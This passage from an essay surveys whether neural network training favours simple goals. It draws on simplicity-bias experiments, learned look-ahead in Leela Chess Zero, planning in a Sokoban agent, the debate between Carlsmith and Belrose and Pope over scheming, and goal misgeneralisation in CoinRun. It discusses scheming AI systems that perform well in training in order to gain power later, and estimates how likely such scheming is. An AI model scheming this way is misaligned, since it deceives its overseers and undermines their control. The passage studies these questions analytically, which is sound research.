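The first step has good experimental support. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that read seven binary digits and output a 0 or a 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 outputs, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such strings. The researchers set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity, K, by how well its string compresses.

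The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits, so each extra bit roughly halved it. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so the two effects nearly cancelled and all levels of complexity came up about equally often.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the parameters from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test. Networks with the stronger bias made fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern.

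These experiments cover only classification. Mingard and colleagues expect that large models such as GPT-4 also depend on other biases, which arise during training.

K describes the whole table of inputs and outputs, so it differs from policy information, as the million-state policies showed. A function that outputs 1 for five randomly chosen inputs is harder to compress than the even-odd rule but uses fewer bits per decision. A preference for compressible functions would therefore favour the even-odd rule, while a charge for information like the one Wu and Sims used would favour the function with five random exceptions. (Mingard and colleagues also cite earlier work of their own on a bias towards functions with low entropy, which give the same output for most inputs. That bias does favour fewer bits per decision.)

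Neither bias concerns goals as such. The networks in these experiments label inputs, and nobody needs to attribute a goal to them.

### Stored responses and stored goals

Whether a shorter goal makes a function simpler depends on how the network produces its actions. Suppose first that it stores its responses. A chess network that doesn't search needs millions of parameters to play well, although its goal, checkmate, is short to describe. Making the goal even shorter would save no parameters unless it also made good play easier to store.

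Merton's investor is the opposite case. If a network only has to choose her portfolio, it can store "62.5%" whether or not her objective includes 600 monthly weights. Both objectives lead to the same function, so a preference for simple functions can't favour either one. If a network only stores responses, the goal describes what its behaviour achieves, and the network doesn't have to store the goal as well.

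A network that runs a search has to store the objective, a planner and some knowledge of the environment, like the program in the description-length inequality. If two goals need the same planner and the same knowledge, the program for the shorter goal is shorter by the difference in the goals' lengths. The argument's middle step works best for such networks. Even then, two goals that lead to the same action on every possible input produce the same function, so a bias measured over functions can't distinguish them.

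Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to show when training might produce a search. They measure the work that training does in bits, P, and assume that it has to be shared among N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Building a search that does x bits of work in each situation uses up f(x) of the total. Each situation then benefits from

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of work. For example, let P be 1,000 and let a search that does 20 bits of work take 400 bits to build. With 10 kinds of situation, each gets 100 bits without the search and 80 with it. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 bits without it and 26 with it. In general, the search is worthwhile once N exceeds f(x)/x, which is 20 here. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model makes many questionable assumptions, but it suggests why varied environments would favour searching over stored responses.

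A penalty on computing time has the opposite effect. It favours stored responses and, in a network that still searches, objectives that are easy to plan for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about passing on its genes. To see a reason not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain directly doesn't need to make that calculation.

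An objective that is easy to plan for can have a long description. A chess program that looks only a few moves ahead plays better if it values extra pieces and a safe king as well as checkmate. Pressure to save computing time can therefore make an objective more elaborate, even though pressure to save memory makes it simpler.

### Networks that look ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for search inside the trained network that suggests moves for Leela Chess Zero, with the engine's own search switched off. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each square of the board.

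"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether the chess network Leela looks ahead. It starts with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move, then discards those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which leaves 22,500. For each puzzle, it considers Leela's first move, the opponent's reply and Leela's second move. If Leela looks ahead, the square where its second move will land should already affect its choice of first move.

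To test this, they used activation patching, replacing the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position, for example one with an added piece. Patching the landing square of Leela's next move in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct choice by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 squares with no special role averaged only 0.55.

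One component of the chess network Leela often passes information from the landing square of a later move to that of the current one. Setting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could predict Leela's next move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that should require look-ahead, and they don't claim that Leela uses it in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replied on the same square Leela had just moved to, usually to capture a piece Leela had sacrificed there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Cruz (2025) confirmed that look-ahead depends strongly on the position in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He also found that the network can process information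 about the board up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails there or something else overrides it. It finds that learned priors override the look-ahead. A network can therefore contain a working search and still act on learned priors.

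Similar evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent called DRC, whose designers gave it no planner or model of the game. They trained classifiers to read planning-related concepts from its activations, traced how plans formed there, and found that changing the activations changed the agent's behaviour. The agent began to form plans at the same stage of training as it began to benefit from extra computing time before acting. Its method resembled a bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, with many parts running in parallel.

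So networks can learn to search even if nobody builds a search into them. But these experiments looked for future moves and plans, and they don't show that the network stores its objective separately, where a shorter one could replace it. Leela's 109 million parameters seem to hold a mixture of look-ahead and stored responses. A preference for simple functions acts on this whole mixture, and the objective may be only a very small part of it.

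### How much a shorter goal would save

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) tried to estimate the size of that part. A scheming AI performs well in training as a way to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to do this, so a very wide range of goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. If training favours simplicity, it could select the simplest of these goals, whereas an AI that pursues the intended goal must have that particular goal, even if a simpler one would produce the same behaviour.

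Carlsmith first considers what it takes to represent a concept such as honesty. If a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters on average. An AI whose goal doesn't involve honesty could save about that many at most. But a capable AI has to understand honesty anyway, if only to predict what people will reward, so it would save only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into its goal.

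Carlsmith imagines a goal as a pointer, an address that picks out one of the concepts the network has stored. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵, an address needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal would save at most about 50 parameters compared with an average one, or one in 20 billion of the network's parameters. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this picture of how networks store goals, but he concludes that the savings are probably tiny. The extra reasoning that scheming requires might easily outweigh them.

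Whether 50 bits is tiny depends on how the bias works. If the rule that Mingard and colleagues found for functions also held for pointers, a goal with a pointer 50 bits shorter would be 2⁵⁰ times as likely. Their experiments don't show whether the rule holds for pointers.

Even under that rule, which strongly favours any one short goal over any one long goal, most learned goals could be elaborate. Each extra bit halves the probability of a given pointer but doubles the number of possible pointers, so every length would be about equally likely overall. If pointers range from 1 to 50 bits, only 20% of learned goals would have a pointer of 10 bits or fewer.

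Carlsmith raises two other doubts. If training really did select the simplest possible goal regardless of how it got there, and that goal happened to be "maximize hydrogen", an agent trained to collect gold coins should end up wanting hydrogen. He finds this implausible and expects learned goals to have some connection with what mattered in training. He also points out that a preference for simple theories helps a network because patterns in the world tend to be simple. There is no corresponding true goal for the network to discover, so this reason for the bias applies poorly to goals. (The bias that Mingard and colleagues measured is already there before a network has seen any data, however, so it might affect goals without helping the network.)

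### The argument from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this way of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) defines a counting argument as one that starts from a space with many more Xs than Ys and concludes that we are much more likely to get an X unless there is strong reason to expect a Y. Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. One experiment trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers, out of 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets nearly all the others wrong, but the network learned to add.

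They parody the simplicity argument in a similar way. A network that memorises can do something very simple on new problems, such as always answering zero, while one that generalises has to give many different answers. On this reasoning, memorising is simpler, so training should prefer it.

Description length doesn't support the parody. To describe a function that adds correctly on 992 randomly chosen problems and answers zero everywhere else, we have to list those problems, which takes about 18,000 bits. A rule for addition takes a few lines. One reply under the essay adds that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, as Mingard and colleagues found in their small networks. Counting parameter settings instead of functions predicts that networks will generalise.

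One participant later calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". A short specification leaves the remaining bits free, so many programs share it. The participant's example is a program that contains only the words "The goal is" and then reads whatever happens to be in memory. This program is shorter than one that names a particular goal, but its goal is random and may be elaborate. Another participant asks what counting contributes once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity, since the weights then determine the result. A third answers that under any reasonable weighting, most of the goals that fit the training data are still not the ones people want. That could be true whether learned goals are simple or elaborate.

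Belrose and Pope also object to the word "simple". If it means "has a short description in a language that gives likely things short descriptions", then the claim that simple goals are likely is circular. If it refers to the biases of real networks, we have to measure those biases, and they can conflict. One bias they mention favours functions whose outputs change little as the inputs change. It would disfavour the digit-shifting environment's policy, which has a short description but keeps switching between actions.

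Their deepest disagreement is with the middle step. They think a trained network learns a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and that people may describe the result as pursuing a goal. Even an explicit search might not change this. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. "Avoid lawsuits" is a short objective, but the system's behaviour depends on which plans the language model generates and on the classifier's mistakes. With enough plans to choose from, the system might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

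The overriding of look-ahead in Leela fits this view, but the plans in the Sokoban agent show that learned behaviour can be more than a set of fixed reactions. The two sides still disagree widely about the risk of scheming. Carlsmith puts it at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed AI that understands its own situation and was trained by standard methods, while Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1% or less for future AI systems.

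### An agent that runs right

The standard example of an agent learning a goal its designers didn't intend comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still play competently, but its behaviour no longer served the goal of getting the coin.

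Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. Most coins lie on the way, and an agent can pick them up without trying, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence that it was even partly looking for coins. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind the agent.

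On the training levels, the coin's position relative to the level never varies, so no policy can use information about it. The agent has to respond to obstacles and enemies, but in the same way whether it is trying to reach the coin or the right-hand wall. A record of its training therefore can't distinguish the two goals, however many bits per decision it contains, and the only way to tell them apart is to move the coin.

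According to one reply to Belrose and Pope, randomising the coin's position in just a couple of percent of training levels fixed the problem in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. Suppose that an agent only chooses between left and right, and that the coin is behind it in 1% of decisions. An agent that goes for the coin then uses 0.08 bits per decision about the coin's position, while one that always runs right uses none. This difference is small, but the agent that always runs right misses every coin behind it, so training can favour the policy of going for the coin.

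Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same failure when the coin was always at the end of the level. They then trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and it learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The policy "go to the coin if it is in the rightmost fifth, and otherwise run right" would have fit the training levels equally well. That policy needs an extra condition, so a preference for simple functions would explain why the agent didn't learn it.

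The same preference would explain why the original agent ran right, since a policy that ignores the coin is simpler than one that looks for it. But "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are both very short goals, and an agent that runs right out of habit might have no goal at all. CoinRun is therefore good evidence that training can select a simple function among those that fit, but little evidence about whether training favours simple goals over elaborate ones.
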